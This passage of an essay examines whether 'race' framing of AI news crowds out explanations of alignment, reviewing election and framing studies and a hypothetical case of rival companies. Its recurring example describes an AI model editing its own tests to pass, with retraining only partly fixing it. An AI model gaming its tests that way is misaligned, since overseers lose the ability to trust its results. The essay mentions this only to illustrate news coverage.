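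The most useful test involving news coverage comes from South Korea. The ferry Sewol sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 people, most of them school students. Public anger turned first on President Park Geun-hye's government for the botched rescue, and later on the ferry's fugitive owner, Yu Byung-eun. Many Koreans suspected the government was using Yu as a scapegoat. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, tracked coverage of the disaster for 122 days and asked whether attention to Yu took attention away from the government.

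News about Yu seems to have crowded out news about the government. After Jang and Park controlled for the day of the week and the long-term trend, a rise of one standard deviation in online news about Yu was associated with a fall of 0.29 in news about the government. Four newspapers, two conservative and two liberal, showed the same pattern, with falls between 0.28 and 0.42. So did Twitter (0.36) and blogs (0.25), where space isn't limited. Jang and Park suspect that the limit there is how much people can attend to.

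This resembles the AI case more closely than Zhu's does, because the government and Yu were two sides of one story, as rivalry and safety are. But Jang and Park state their hypothesis in terms of daily article volumes and plot their trends as proportions. If the regressions also used proportions, some of the drop in the government's share could reflect extra articles about Yu, even if the number about the government did not fall.

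### When a contest brings an audience

News coverage of some subjects rises together. Zhu himself cites research in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. On Swedish public television's main news programme between 1961 and 2010, when one kind of environmental problem got heavy coverage, others tended to get more too. Coverage of the politics and the science of stem cells probably also rose together in 2001.

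A contest also seems to attract readers. The American Press Institute (2016) checked local election stories for three strategy elements: polls, fundraising and remarks on who was ahead. Stories with more of these got more page views, but readers didn't spend longer on them, and no more visits came from social media. This evidence covers only half of the expanding model, which also requires that people who come for the contest then read something else. Important races also have both more polls and more interested voters, so the strategy elements may not have caused the extra page views.

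The same finding can support the fixed model. An editor who learns that stories about who is ahead get more clicks has a reason to assign more of them, which leaves her reporters less time for other stories.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose a country's newspapers run 1,000 stories about AI in a month, and 100 of them explain a safety problem. Then two companies start competing for the lead. A year later the papers run 4,000 AI stories a month, and 200 explain a safety problem. The number of safety stories has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10 percent to 5. A critic of race coverage could correctly cite the smaller share, and an editor defending it could correctly cite the larger number.

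The number of explanations matters to people who search for them. A teacher preparing a lesson on AI has 200 to choose from instead of 100, and the other 3,800 stories hardly get in her way. People who read whatever turns up are affected by the share of stories that are explanations, and how much depends on whether coverage of the rivalry leads them to read more. The table assumes that readers come across AI stories at random.

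| Reader | AI stories read in a month, before and after | Explanations met, on average | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the same amount | 20, then 20 | 2, then 1 | 12%, then 36% |
| Reads twice as much | 20, then 40 | 2, then 2 | 12%, then 13% |
| Reads four times as much | 20, then 80 | 2, then 4 | 12%, then 2% |
| Newcomer drawn by the contest | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0.25 | 100%, then 77% |

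When the amount of AI news quadruples, a reader has to double her reading to see as many explanations of alignment as before. If she always spends fifteen minutes on the news, she sees half as many. Someone new to AI news gains regardless, though she will most likely finish the month without reading an explanation.

Assuming that people read stories at random probably makes the second month look better than it would be. If editors put stories about the contest on the front page and explanations in the science section, someone who reads only the front page will see fewer than one explanation in twenty stories. A recommendation system that favours whatever gets clicks would have a similar effect.

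Neither figure shows whether the rivalry displaced explanations, because that depends on what the newspapers would have published that month without it. They might have stayed at 1,000 stories and 100 explanations, in which case the rivalry added 100 explanations. Or AI might have spread into offices and schools anyway and led to the same 4,000 stories. At the old rate, 400 of those would have been explanations, so the rivalry would have reduced the number by 200.

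### What the election data show

Johanna Dunaway and Regina Lawrence come close to claiming that game framing displaces other coverage. Their 2015 study, summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *‘Horse race’ reporting of elections can harm voters, candidates, news outlets* (2019), covers 10,784 articles that 259 newspapers published about elections for governor and the US Senate in 2004, 2006 and 2008, from the start of September to election day. Coders judged the primary focus of each story. Game-framed stories were most common in close races and in the last weeks before the vote. Newspapers owned by corporations or large chains ran more of them than newspapers with a single owner. Dunaway and Lawrence had expected companies with public shareholders to use the frame most, but privately owned large chains were slightly more likely to use it when races were of average closeness.

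Dunaway and Lawrence write that newspapers of many types converge on the game in a close race, and that "by extension" such stories will crowd out stories about policy. Their data support the convergence but not the crowding out. When each story has one primary focus, a rise in the proportion of game stories means only that policy stories make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories on a safe Senate race, five mainly about the game and five mainly about policy. On a close race it runs thirty, twenty about the game and ten about policy. The game share rises from half to two-thirds, as they would predict, but the number of policy stories doubles.

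They may still be right. Their newspapers were printed and had limited space, and a small paper may have only one political reporter to send either to the candidate's speech on schools or to the polling firm. The pattern near election day could also arise because a newspaper that described both candidates' school plans in September has little new to add in late October. Counting policy stories per newspaper and per race, instead of the proportion of stories about the game, would help settle the question, and the articles they collected look suitable for that.

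A similar caution applies to the complaint that election news neglects policy. Policy issues accounted for 10 percent of the 2016 presidential election coverage that Thomas Patterson examined, according to The Journalist's Resource. That is a small share, but of an enormous amount of news. A voter who wanted to compare tax plans could find articles that did so, though one who casually watched the evening news may well have missed them.

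Dunaway and Lawrence's finding on close races could be tested on AI coverage, using model rankings to measure how close the competition is. If the finding carries over, race framing should peak when the leading models are nearly level and fade when one company is far ahead, across newspapers of different kinds.

### The nearest experiment on AI

In 2023, many researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and faked images, made the related complaint that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

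Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on their group, the headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every study included every question.

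Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first study, the catastrophe headlines also raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18. The one worrying result was in the second study, where participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of what they had read.

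In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

This finding counts against a simple version of the fixed model, in which concern about one side of AI reduces concern about another. Anyone who says that race stories distract people from safety has to explain why catastrophe stories don't distract them from bias. Several explanations are possible, and they limit how far the finding applies to race stories.

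Catastrophe and bias are both dangers, so a headline about machines escaping human control may prepare readers to believe that AI can also go wrong in hiring. A headline about Ostrel taking the lead contains no such warning, and may even suggest that the products are getting better.

The experiments also measured concern rather than understanding. Someone might rate the danger of losing control of AI at nine out of ten without knowing how a model learns to edit its own tests. Crowding out, as critics of race coverage mean it, would leave that rating unchanged but keep that person from learning the explanation. The design also couldn't detect displacement, because every participant read the headlines they were given. In ordinary life, someone with a few minutes to read might open the race story and never get to the safety story.

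People can pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If AI news works the same way, a survey of how worried people are about safety could show no decline even if hardly any of them were still reading about it.

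Institutions might behave differently from individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Most of what is on record from after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 doesn't look like distraction. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings than before. But three of the four sessions on risk at the British government's AI summit in November dealt with subjects related to extinction.

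These facts are weak evidence for the same reason as the doubled volume in the worked example. Interest in AI as a whole was soaring in 2023, so searches for algorithmic bias could have risen, but by less than they otherwise would have. The Ford Foundation may also have decided on its August grant before the warnings reached the front pages.

### How to catch displacement in the act

The cleanest approach would use events whose timing has nothing to do with safety research, such as funding announcements, which companies schedule themselves and which set off bursts of stories about who is ahead. Researchers could count the stories explaining an alignment problem across many outlets in the week after each announcement and compare that count with the number expected from the season, the day of the week and the trend, much as Jang and Park did for the ferry. They should count these stories rather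 than measure their share of coverage. If the count falls below the expected number, race stories displaced explanations. If it holds steady while race stories multiply, only the share has fallen. If it rises, the expanding model is right, at least about newspapers.

Model launches come more often than large funding rounds but are harder to interpret. A company that releases a model often publishes its safety tests the same day, which gives reporters something to explain. Reporters might then publish more explanations after a launch even if race coverage was displacing some.

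One announcement would not be enough to detect a drop of a fifth. At 200 explanatory stories a month, an average week has about 47, and chance alone moves that figure by about seven either way, so a drop of nine would hardly stand out. Over twenty announcements, the expected number is about 930, and a drop of a fifth would be 187 stories, against chance variation of about 30. Real news comes in clumps, which increases the variation, so a careful team would want more than twenty announcements.

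Researchers could also save a copy of one news site's front page every 15 minutes for a day and record which stories move down or disappear when a story about a new leader in the AI race goes up. The displaced story might be about a model that deceived its testers, or it might be about football. If it is usually about football, Zhu's picture of a front page with eight fixed slots would be correct, but the critics would be wrong that safety coverage loses space to stories about rivalry.

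Neither design detects an alignment article that went unwritten because the only reporter who could have written it spent the week covering a company's valuation. To find such cases, researchers would have to track individual reporters. They could take journalists who have explained alignment at least once, list everything each published over a year, and check whether the explanations stop in weeks when those journalists cover the race.

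## Do readers learn less from strategy-framed news?

Even if a news story explains alignment, readers may take in less of the explanation when the story is told as a contest. The best single estimate of this loss for political news comes from a meta-analysis, *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (Zoizner, 2021), which pooled 54 findings from 32 published and unpublished studies with 38,658 participants in total. Strategic coverage lowered people's knowledge of the substance of politics (d = −0.31).

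The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of people who read issue-framed news score above the average reader of strategy-framed news, compared with 50 percent if the frame made no difference. A randomly chosen reader of issue-framed news would outscore a randomly chosen reader of strategy-framed news about 59 percent of the time. On a ten-question quiz with a standard deviation of two questions, the averages would differ by about 0.6 of a question.

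Strategy framing modestly lowers average quiz scores. The loss could build up for someone who reads strategy-framed news every day, or it could fade because the same facts appear again in other stories. We can't determine which from Zoizner's average.

The estimate also rests on fewer than 54 findings, because the 54 cover four outcomes (knowledge, cynicism, opinions of the news itself and political participation) and only some measure knowledge. Including unpublished studies was sensible, since researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish. According to The Journalist's Resource, the studies date from 1997 to 2016, years before ChatGPT.

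An average also hides differences between readers. Zoizner thinks young people are especially susceptible to strategic coverage because they have little experience of the democratic process. He is writing mainly about mistrust, but the same may be true of learning. Several of the experiments below used only college students, and if students are more affected than older readers, those experiments overstate the effect on the general public.

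He also does not conclude that people learn nothing from strategic coverage. They learn about the rivalries instead of the issues in dispute. A reader of "Corvane stumbles, handing Ostrel the lead in AI race" may do very well on a quiz about which company is ahead.

### Three ways to miss the explanation

There are three reasons a reader could finish the Corvane story without knowing that the company's model edited its own tests or why retraining only partly helped.

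Readers may learn less from strategy-framed news because the reporter left the explanation out. A 600-word article with 500 words on Ostrel's lead has only 100 left for anything else.

**Lower placement.** The explanation may come in the sixth paragraph, after most readers have gone.

The reader may skip the explanation even if she reaches it, because the headline has led her to look for who is winning and what the managers' real motives are. A detail about test files then seems irrelevant.

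Any of these would support the critics, but the remedies differ. An editor can fix low placement by moving a paragraph. That may not be enough if the framing steers readers' attention, because the headline and opening would still lead them to look for the wrong thing.

Steered attention, the effect Cappella and Jamieson had in mind, is the hardest to demonstrate because a strategy story usually contains fewer facts about policy than an issue story does. If an experimenter writes one of each and then tests readers on policy, those who read the strategy story may score lower only because it left out the facts being tested. Some of Zoizner's 0.31 may come from this. The Journalist's Resource attributes his result to the public receiving less information about policies and candidates' positions. To separate the three, researchers have to give all readers the same information.

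### Motives do more harm than polls

In *When the Frame Is the Game*, Valentino, Buhr and Beckmann (2001) tested which parts of the strategy frame reduce what readers retain. Attributing candidates' actions to ulterior motives reduced retention, but poll results and the language of war did not reduce it further.

One explanation is that a motive gives readers a reason to ignore the content. If a senator backs a school plan only to win over suburban parents, the details of the plan hardly matter. If Corvane delayed its model as a show for regulators, readers have little reason to remember what its testers found. A poll or a ranking doesn't give readers such a reason, since Ostrel can be ahead and Corvane's model can still edit its tests.

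Critics of AI news mostly complain about the words "race" and "arms race", but those words belong to the game half of the strategy frame, for which Valentino and colleagues found no additional loss. Coverage of the Musk trial, with its speculation about each billionaire's real motives, looks more like the harmful half. One experiment on election news isn't enough to show that the race metaphor is harmless, but it suggests that critics should worry more about analysts who explain away safety warnings than about sports vocabulary in headlines.

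### The same paragraphs in a different order

Trexler (2026), in *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, changed the order of information in news stories while keeping the information the same. In September 2023, he randomly assigned 2,233 American adults to one of five story styles and gave each person three short stories. The stories covered a Texas law that lets a state official take over elections in Harris County, a court fight over New York's congressional districts, and a stalled plan for a Supreme Court code of ethics.

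Trexler calls four of the five styles "under-informative". The conflict style presents the news as a struggle between the parties. The insider jargon style uses names and terms without explaining them. The prediction style treats forecasts as news, and the clickbait style withholds the key fact to get clicks. The fifth, the public interest style, starts with what the event means for policy and democracy. Only conflict and prediction resemble the strategy frame. He groups game and strategy frames under conflict and counts horse-race polling as prediction.

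Each story had a headline, an introduction and four body paragraphs of 64 to 69 words. Everyone got the same four paragraphs, one each in the conflict, jargon, prediction and public interest styles. The paragraph in the reader's assigned style came first, and the other three followed in random order. The headline and a few phrases in the introduction also changed to match the assigned style. Clickbait readers instead got a teasing headline and all four paragraphs in random order. In the New York story, the first body paragraph for conflict readers described the parties accusing each other of hijacking the process, while the one for public interest readers explained that a neutral official had drawn the current districts to make elections more competitive.

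Participants had unlimited time to read the first story, up to 60 seconds for the second and up to 30 for the third. After each story they answered four multiple-choice questions about it. The last column of the table pools the four under-informative styles and shows how many fewer questions their readers got right than readers of the public interest style.

| Time allowed | Words read at the median pace | How far that gets | Fewer correct answers, out of 4 |
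|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (median 85 seconds) | All 310 or so | The end | 0.095 |
| 60 seconds | About 220 | Middle of the third body paragraph | 0.393 |
| 30 seconds | About 110 | End of the first body paragraph | 0.641 |

The two middle columns are rough calculations based on the time the median participant spent on the first story. The loss without a time limit is small enough that it could be chance (one-tailed p = 0.052). The loss at 30 seconds is large, up to a third of the median participant's correct answers.

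Much of this comes from how Trexler chose his questions. All four were about points made most clearly in the public interest paragraph, which the public interest group, his control group, always saw first. After 30 seconds at the median pace, control readers have just finished the paragraph with the answers, while conflict readers have just finished one about the parties' quarrel and have to guess the answers or infer them from hints. If Trexler had asked who accused whom of what, the conflict readers would probably have scored higher than the control group.

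The experiment therefore shows that people in a hurry learn what comes first, which in a conflict story is the conflict. It doesn't show that people learn less overall from such a story. Trexler accepts that most of the loss comes from the order of the material, but makes the fair point that it still matters because editors decide what goes at the top. The quiz is also a reasonable test of the crowding-out claim, because it covers the one kind of knowledge the claim is about. Critics of race coverage don't mind if readers know less about Ostrel's lead.

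Trexler also tested whether the story's style affected recall beyond changing the order of its paragraphs. The clickbait group read the paragraphs in random order, so he used that group to estimate how much recall falls just because the public interest paragraph comes later. The conflict, jargon and prediction styles reduced recall by more than that. The most likely reason is that readers inferred from the headline and first paragraph what the story was about, and read the rest accordingly. This is some of the best evidence that framing steers attention, because all the readers were given the same four paragraphs.

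Readers of the conflict style recalled the least under time pressure. At 60 seconds they recalled less than readers of the jargon style (p = 0.046) and probably less than readers of the prediction (p = 0.064) and clickbait (p = 0.078) styles. At 30 seconds they clearly recalled less than the jargon and clickbait groups. Some of that gap may not be due to the conflict frame, since the jargon paragraph repeats many of the same details in harder language, and a quarter of the clickbait stories would have had the public interest paragraph first by chance. Still, strategy framing probably reduces recall by no less than the pooled figures in the table, at least for hurried readers.

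The loss also depended on how closely people followed politics. In Trexler's model, the loss at 60 seconds was 0.80 of a question for the least engaged participants and about 0.14 for the most engaged. Experienced readers can probably find the important paragraph quickly or infer its content from the others. At 30 seconds the gap nearly disappeared, with losses of 0.69 for the least engaged and 0.60 for the most engaged.

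Readers barely noticed. Trexler asked them to rate how informative, useful and newsworthy each story was, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1. The public interest stories averaged about 0.70. In the 30-second condition, where readers of the other styles had lost the most, they rated their stories only 0.025 lower. An editor who relies on reader satisfaction will therefore get hardly any warning. (Trexler thinks this helps explain why newspapers keep using these styles.)

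The design may have made the losses smaller than they would be in ordinary life. The time limits came in the same order for everyone, so by the third story participants had taken two quizzes and, unlike someone scrolling past a story on her phone, expected another and knew what sort of facts to look for.

### Knowing a reason and thinking of it

In Trexler's experiment, readers saw the frame before the facts. Ohio State University's *Media Coverage Influences Value of Presidential Debates for Viewers, Study Finds* (2012) describes two experiments that reversed this order. Raymond Pingree, Rosanne Scholl and Andrea Quenette showed 698 students five minutes of the first 2004 debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry. Some students then read nothing, while the others read one of two nearly identical 400-word articles about the clip. One article emphasised the candidates' positions, and the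 other emphasised their performance and character.

The students then wrote down how they would discuss the clip with a friend, and the researchers counted the policy reasons they gave, such as wanting tax cuts to stimulate the economy rather than just wanting more tax cuts. Students who had read the policy article gave the most reasons, followed by those who had read nothing and then those who had read the game article. In a second experiment, with 1,207 students and a 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, participants again gave more policy reasons after reading the policy article than after reading the game article.

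Most framing experiments compare one frame only with another, but this one also included students who read nothing. Reading a game-framed article seems to have left students with less to say about policy than reading no article.

But reading an article can't erase the facts people learned from a debate they had already watched. Scholl and colleagues, including Pingree, report that the same research found no effect on how many reasons students could list when asked directly. The students who read the game article apparently still knew the reasons but didn't think to mention them. This fits Pingree's explanation that most people can think about politics both as a game and as a way of solving problems, and that coverage draws their attention to one or the other.

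It is debatable whether that counts as crowding out. A reader who can explain reward hacking if asked, but who talks only about Ostrel's lead over dinner, hasn't lost any understanding. But her friends miss a chance to learn about reward hacking, and people learn a good deal of what they know about subjects like AI from each other.

In a later experiment, Scholl and colleagues presented the frame before the information. Each of 281 students read one of the two stem cell passages, about either principles or political point-scoring. Some then watched just over three minutes of CNN clips about the science. Finally, all the students listed as many reasons as they could for and against stem cell research.

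Students who read about principles and then watched the video listed about 20 percent more reasons for their own side than students in the other groups. Those who read about political point-scoring and then watched the video listed no more of these reasons than students who hadn't seen it. The frame made no significant difference to how many reasons students gave for the side they disagreed with. The measure is crude because the researchers counted every box a student filled in, without checking whether it contained a reason.

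The experiment by Veenstra and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with the strategy passage leaving students better at correcting their mistakes. They used the same fictional expert and CNN clips chosen in the same way, possibly as part of the same survey. But instead of asking for reasons, they asked the students six true-or-false questions before and after. The advantage of the strategy passage depended on the video. Among students who saw no video, those who read about values corrected more (29 percent against 18), although the difference was only weakly significant.

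Veenstra and colleagues' explanation is that a clash of values reminds people of opinions they already hold, and they rely on those. A strategy passage brings to mind less that is useful, so people pay more attention to the information that follows. In support of this, the strategy passage's advantage came mainly from students who read political blogs, who probably had the most settled opinions.

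The two results are compatible if the frame affects facts and reasons differently. A student may learn from the video that a statement about stem cells is false without being any readier to argue for or against the research. Understanding alignment involves both kinds of learning. A true-or-false question could test whether readers know the fact that a model edited its tests. Explaining why retraining on those tests didn't stop the model from editing others is closer to giving reasons, where the strategy passage did worse. Neither experiment included an issue-framed passage, so they can't show how a race story would compare with a straightforward account of the problem.

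### What months of news can teach

Experiments usually give people one or a few stories. In ordinary life, people read the news for weeks, and a story that teaches them little may lead them to others that teach them more.

Zhao and Bleske (1998), in *Horse-race polls and audience issue learning*, tested the critics' assumption that polls compete with issues. They ran three studies during the 1992 presidential election: a controlled experiment, a statewide survey, and a survey that interviewed people in three counties twice. In all three, horse-race polls were associated with more knowledge of the issues. Zhao and Bleske think that polls increase people's attention to other election news, including news about policy. In both surveys, people who saw or paid attention to more polls also followed more general election coverage, and those who followed more of it knew more about the issues.

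The surveys can't establish that following polls led people to learn about policy, since someone who finds politics interesting will both follow the polls and know the candidates' policies. The experiment is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Valentino and colleagues' finding that polls don't add to the damage done by talk of motives. But Zhao and Bleske's theory requires the policy story to be close at hand. A television viewer who tuned in for the latest poll in 1992 might also have sat through a report on health care, whereas someone who taps on a story about model rankings today may well see another one next.

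More recently, Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026) found in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* that people who use traditional news media, especially public broadcasters, tend to know more about politics. People who get news from social media and messaging apps typically know less and hold more false beliefs. These are correlations, which may arise because people who care about politics choose different sources.

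Barabas and Jerit (2009), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*, looked more closely than Zhao and Bleske or Van Aelst and colleagues at how many stories it takes to teach people a particular fact. They collected 23 American surveys, each of which asked several questions about one recent event, such as a bill or a government report. For each question, they counted how many stories from the Associated Press, USA Today and the CBS Evening News had contained the correct answer in the previous six weeks. Because each person answered several questions, they could compare what that person knew about well-covered and neglected parts of the same event, so differences in education or interest between people couldn't explain the result.

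In a 1997 survey about President Bill Clinton's health proposals, 14 percent of respondents knew about his plan to expand long-term care, which no story had mentioned. Nine stories mentioned the proposal to cover more of the working poor, and 71 percent knew about it. Eighteen mentioned the proposal to cover more children, and nearly 80 percent knew about that. Across 113 such comparisons, the share of respondents who knew the better-covered fact was 15 percentage points higher on average. Stories after the first nine or so added little.

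Where stories appeared mattered about as much as how many there were. Barabas and Jerit estimate a gain of 19.5 points for an issue with many stories but few on the front page, and 20.6 points for an issue with few stories, prominently placed. An issue with many stories, prominently placed, would gain 34.4 points. These gains are more persuasive than laboratory results because they come from people's ordinary news habits. They last for some weeks, although they were smaller for events more than a month old.

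Barabas and Jerit counted only stories that contained the correct answer, which is the most important detail for the argument about AI. Four thousand AI stories a month would teach the public nothing about alignment if none explained it. But Barabas and Jerit did not sort the stories by frame. An article about Clinton outmanoeuvring the Republicans counted if it mentioned the children's proposal, so strategy stories may have supplied some of the learning.

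These results also change how to read the previous section's example, in which the number of explanatory stories doubled while their share of AI news halved. If people learn mostly from the first few stories that carry a fact, the total and the share matter less than whether a given fact about alignment gets into nine or ten prominent stories. Rivalry then hurts understanding if it pushes such stories off the front page, and helps if a fight between two companies puts a safety problem there.

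Barabas and Jerit's questions had short answers, such as whether a proposal was part of a plan. People could learn a similar fact from the news, such as that Corvane's model still edits some tests after retraining. But their results don't show that nine stories would teach anyone why the model does this.

### From Medicare to alignment

Experiments that test any of this on AI news are hard to find, if they exist. The closest described so far, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines, measured how worried people were, not what they had learned. The findings from political news therefore carry over to AI only if readers respond to an unfamiliar subject in the same way. Most people know less about alignment than about taxes or health care, and there are good reasons to think this could either strengthen or weaken the effect.

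One reason to expect a larger effect is that people fill gaps in a story from what they already know. A voter who skims a story and sees "Medicare" and "cuts" can guess roughly what the dispute is about, but a reader who sees "reward hacking" may think somebody broke into a computer. In Trexler's 60-second condition, the people who knew and cared least about politics lost the most. On alignment, nearly everyone is in that position, including people who know a lot about politics.

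Explanations of alignment are also hard to follow when skimmed, because the parts depend on each other. To see why retraining only partly helped Corvane, a reader has to know that the model learns from scores, that the testers scored it on a limited set of tests, and that it may behave differently outside those tests. If she misses one sentence, she can lose the whole argument. Few other stories will repeat the explanation, whereas someone who misses an article on taxes in March will probably get another chance in April.

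The effect could be smaller for alignment, because if an issue-framed article also leaves most people puzzled, both groups will score close to zero on a quiz and the frame will make little difference. In Pingree's experiments, the game-framed article seems to have drawn students away from policy thoughts they already had, which can't happen to readers who have no thoughts about alignment. The story may also be more memorable. A machine that rewrote the tests meant to check it is stranger than a stalled code of ethics, and some readers might remember it even if it appears in the sixth paragraph.

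General research on learning doesn't settle the question. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, a meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes by Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, starts from the observation that prior knowledge can help learning through some processes and hinder it through others. Veenstra and colleagues' blog readers may be an example of the hindrance. Their many opinions on stem cells seem to have interfered with learning when a passage about values brought those opinions to mind.

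In *Same News Frames, Different Issues*, Shehata, Glogger and colleagues (2024) compared how an economic consequences frame affects people's views over time of climate change, which is regularly in the news, and antimicrobial resistance, which is not. A similar study could compare the effects of a strategy frame on alignment and on taxes, but it would need to test what people learned, whereas Shehata and colleagues studied how people interpreted the problems.

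The three ways readers can miss an explanation don't apply equally well to AI news. Low placement is the most likely to apply, because its effect depends mainly on how long people read, and they don't have more time for an article because it is about AI. Steered attention is less certain. Talk of motives could do more harm in AI news than in politics, since the public has long experience of discounting what politicians say and may not yet have decided how far to discount an AI company's account of its own faults. Or readers may already discount that account so heavily that another cynical analyst makes no difference. Experiments can't show how much information is missing from AI news, which has to be measured by counting what reporters explain.

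## Does strategy framing make people distrust safety warnings?

A reader can understand a report that Corvane's model edits its own tests and still not believe it, because she thinks AI companies say whatever suits them. Experiments on political news show fairly clearly that a story about a person's motives makes readers think worse of that person. It is less clear whether readers also come to distrust others like that person, and nobody seems to have tested any of this on warnings about AI.

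### How one motive becomes a habit

In Cappella and Jamieson's account, cynicism builds up from individual stories. A reporter explains a senator's support for a school plan by the votes it will win him, and a reader with no better explanation accepts it. After many such stories, she assumes without the reporter's help that the next senator is also after votes, and then that the whole Senate works this way. *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism* (Cappella and Jamieson, 1996) suggests that cynicism about the news media is an indirect result.

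In the same article they claim only that strategy frames activate cynicism, and leave open whether the frames create it. If a story only reminds a reader of suspicions she already had, the newspaper isn't to blame for them, and the effect could wear off by the next morning.

*The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy*, the meta-analysis that supplied the average loss of knowledge, reports an average rise in cynicism of almost the same size (d = 0.32). Strategic coverage also lowers people's opinion of the news items (d = −0.22). This is some evidence that distrust extends to the press, though a person can think an article is poor without distrusting newspapers.

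Zoizner found no evidence that strategic coverage reduces participation on average. This doesn't support Cappella and Jamieson's claim that cynicism drives citizens out of public life, which they made in *Spiral of Cynicism*, their book on a Philadelphia mayoral race and the American fight over health care reform. Strategic coverage may even do some good. *Strategy News Is Good News* (Zoizner, Shenhav and colleagues, 2020) links it to lower affective polarization, the dislike that supporters of rival parties feel for each other.

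### What the experiments measured

De Vreese and Elenbaas (2008), in *Media in the Game of Politics*, ran two experiments in the Netherlands that show the first step of the mechanism. They wrote newspaper articles about two real European commissioners. One proposed opening up the health care market, and the other wanted to share airline passengers' details with American intelligence agencies. Each article had four versions, which shared the same four paragraphs of facts and differed only in the headline, the opening and one paragraph in the middle. Across both experiments, 863 people each read one version.

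The ordinary strategy version described the commissioner as being on a "meticulously thought-out charm offensive" with his prestige at stake. A second version was about his spin doctors, and a third was about his quarrel with journalists. The fourth described only the proposal. Readers then rated his motives and honesty from 1 to 7, with 7 being the most cynical.

| Version of the article | Health care | Air security |
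|---|---|---|
| The proposal only | 4.12 | 4.20 |
| Tactics and motives | 4.55 | 4.53 |
| Spin doctors | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Quarrel with the press | 4.38 | 4.25 |

The gap between the first two rows is about d = 0.55 for health care and 0.44 for air security, both above the average in the meta-analysis. The quarrel with the press made little difference. De Vreese and Elenbaas think this is because the quarrel article did not show the commissioner chasing power or popularity, and some readers may have felt sorry for him. So conflict alone does not seem to make readers very cynical. If this carries over to AI, "Ostrel overtakes Corvane" should damage trust less than an analyst's remark that Corvane's caution is a show for regulators. Valentino and colleagues found the same division when they measured what readers retain.

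I'd discount these numbers a little, because on two of the scale's five items people rate whether the politician cares about winning and whether he was manipulative. People who have just read that he wants "to win the battle" will tend to agree. That doesn't show that they would distrust the next commissioner, since they may only have read the article and believed the reporter.

Jackson (2011), in *Strategic media, cynical public?*, ran a British experiment that measured cynicism about the particular issue in the news separately from cynicism about politics in general. Strategy framing raised cynicism about the issue among some readers but had a minimal effect on cynicism about politics in general.

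The theory is about the effect of years of news, so reading one article is a weak test of it. De Vreese and Elenbaas cite surveys in several countries that come closer to testing it. Cynicism grew most among people whose newspapers and programmes carried the most strategic news, even after the researchers controlled for how distrustful people already were. This fits a slow spread of cynicism, although people who choose cynical news may also have been growing more cynical for other reasons.

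### Which readers become more cynical

Jackson found the effect only among people who were less engaged with politics and knew less about it, while De Vreese and Elenbaas concluded that knowledgeable people were more strongly affected. These results conflict less than they seem to. The ordinary strategy version made the Dutch readers more cynical to about the same degree regardless of how much they knew. Knowledge made a difference only for the stories about spin doctors in the health care experiment and, weakly, for those about the quarrel with the press in the other experiment.

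De Vreese and Elenbaas's explanation is that behind-the-scenes stories are complicated, and readers need to know something about politics to see what they imply. Anyone who has seen an advertisement can understand the accusation that an AI company is talking up its product to please investors, but the accusation that it wants regulation in order to ruin its smaller competitors makes sense only to readers who know how a costly rule can help the firms it applies to. If the same is true of AI news, politically experienced readers might be the ones who find the second accusation most convincing.

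The effect of strategy news also depends on the country. For *Cynics all around?* (2013), researchers analysed 48,892 news items and interviewed 22,791 people in 21 countries twice, around the 2009 European Parliament elections. Strategy news affected cynicism in countries with better governance, plausibly because scheming surprises people more when they expect honest government. Americans in 2026 seem to expect scheming from AI companies, so they may have had little trust left to lose when they read another story about a founder's motives.

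### September and October 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, drawn from AFP and Reuters, reports that on Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, and that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. By the following Wednesday ABC News had moved on, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), to how hard the agreement would be to carry out.

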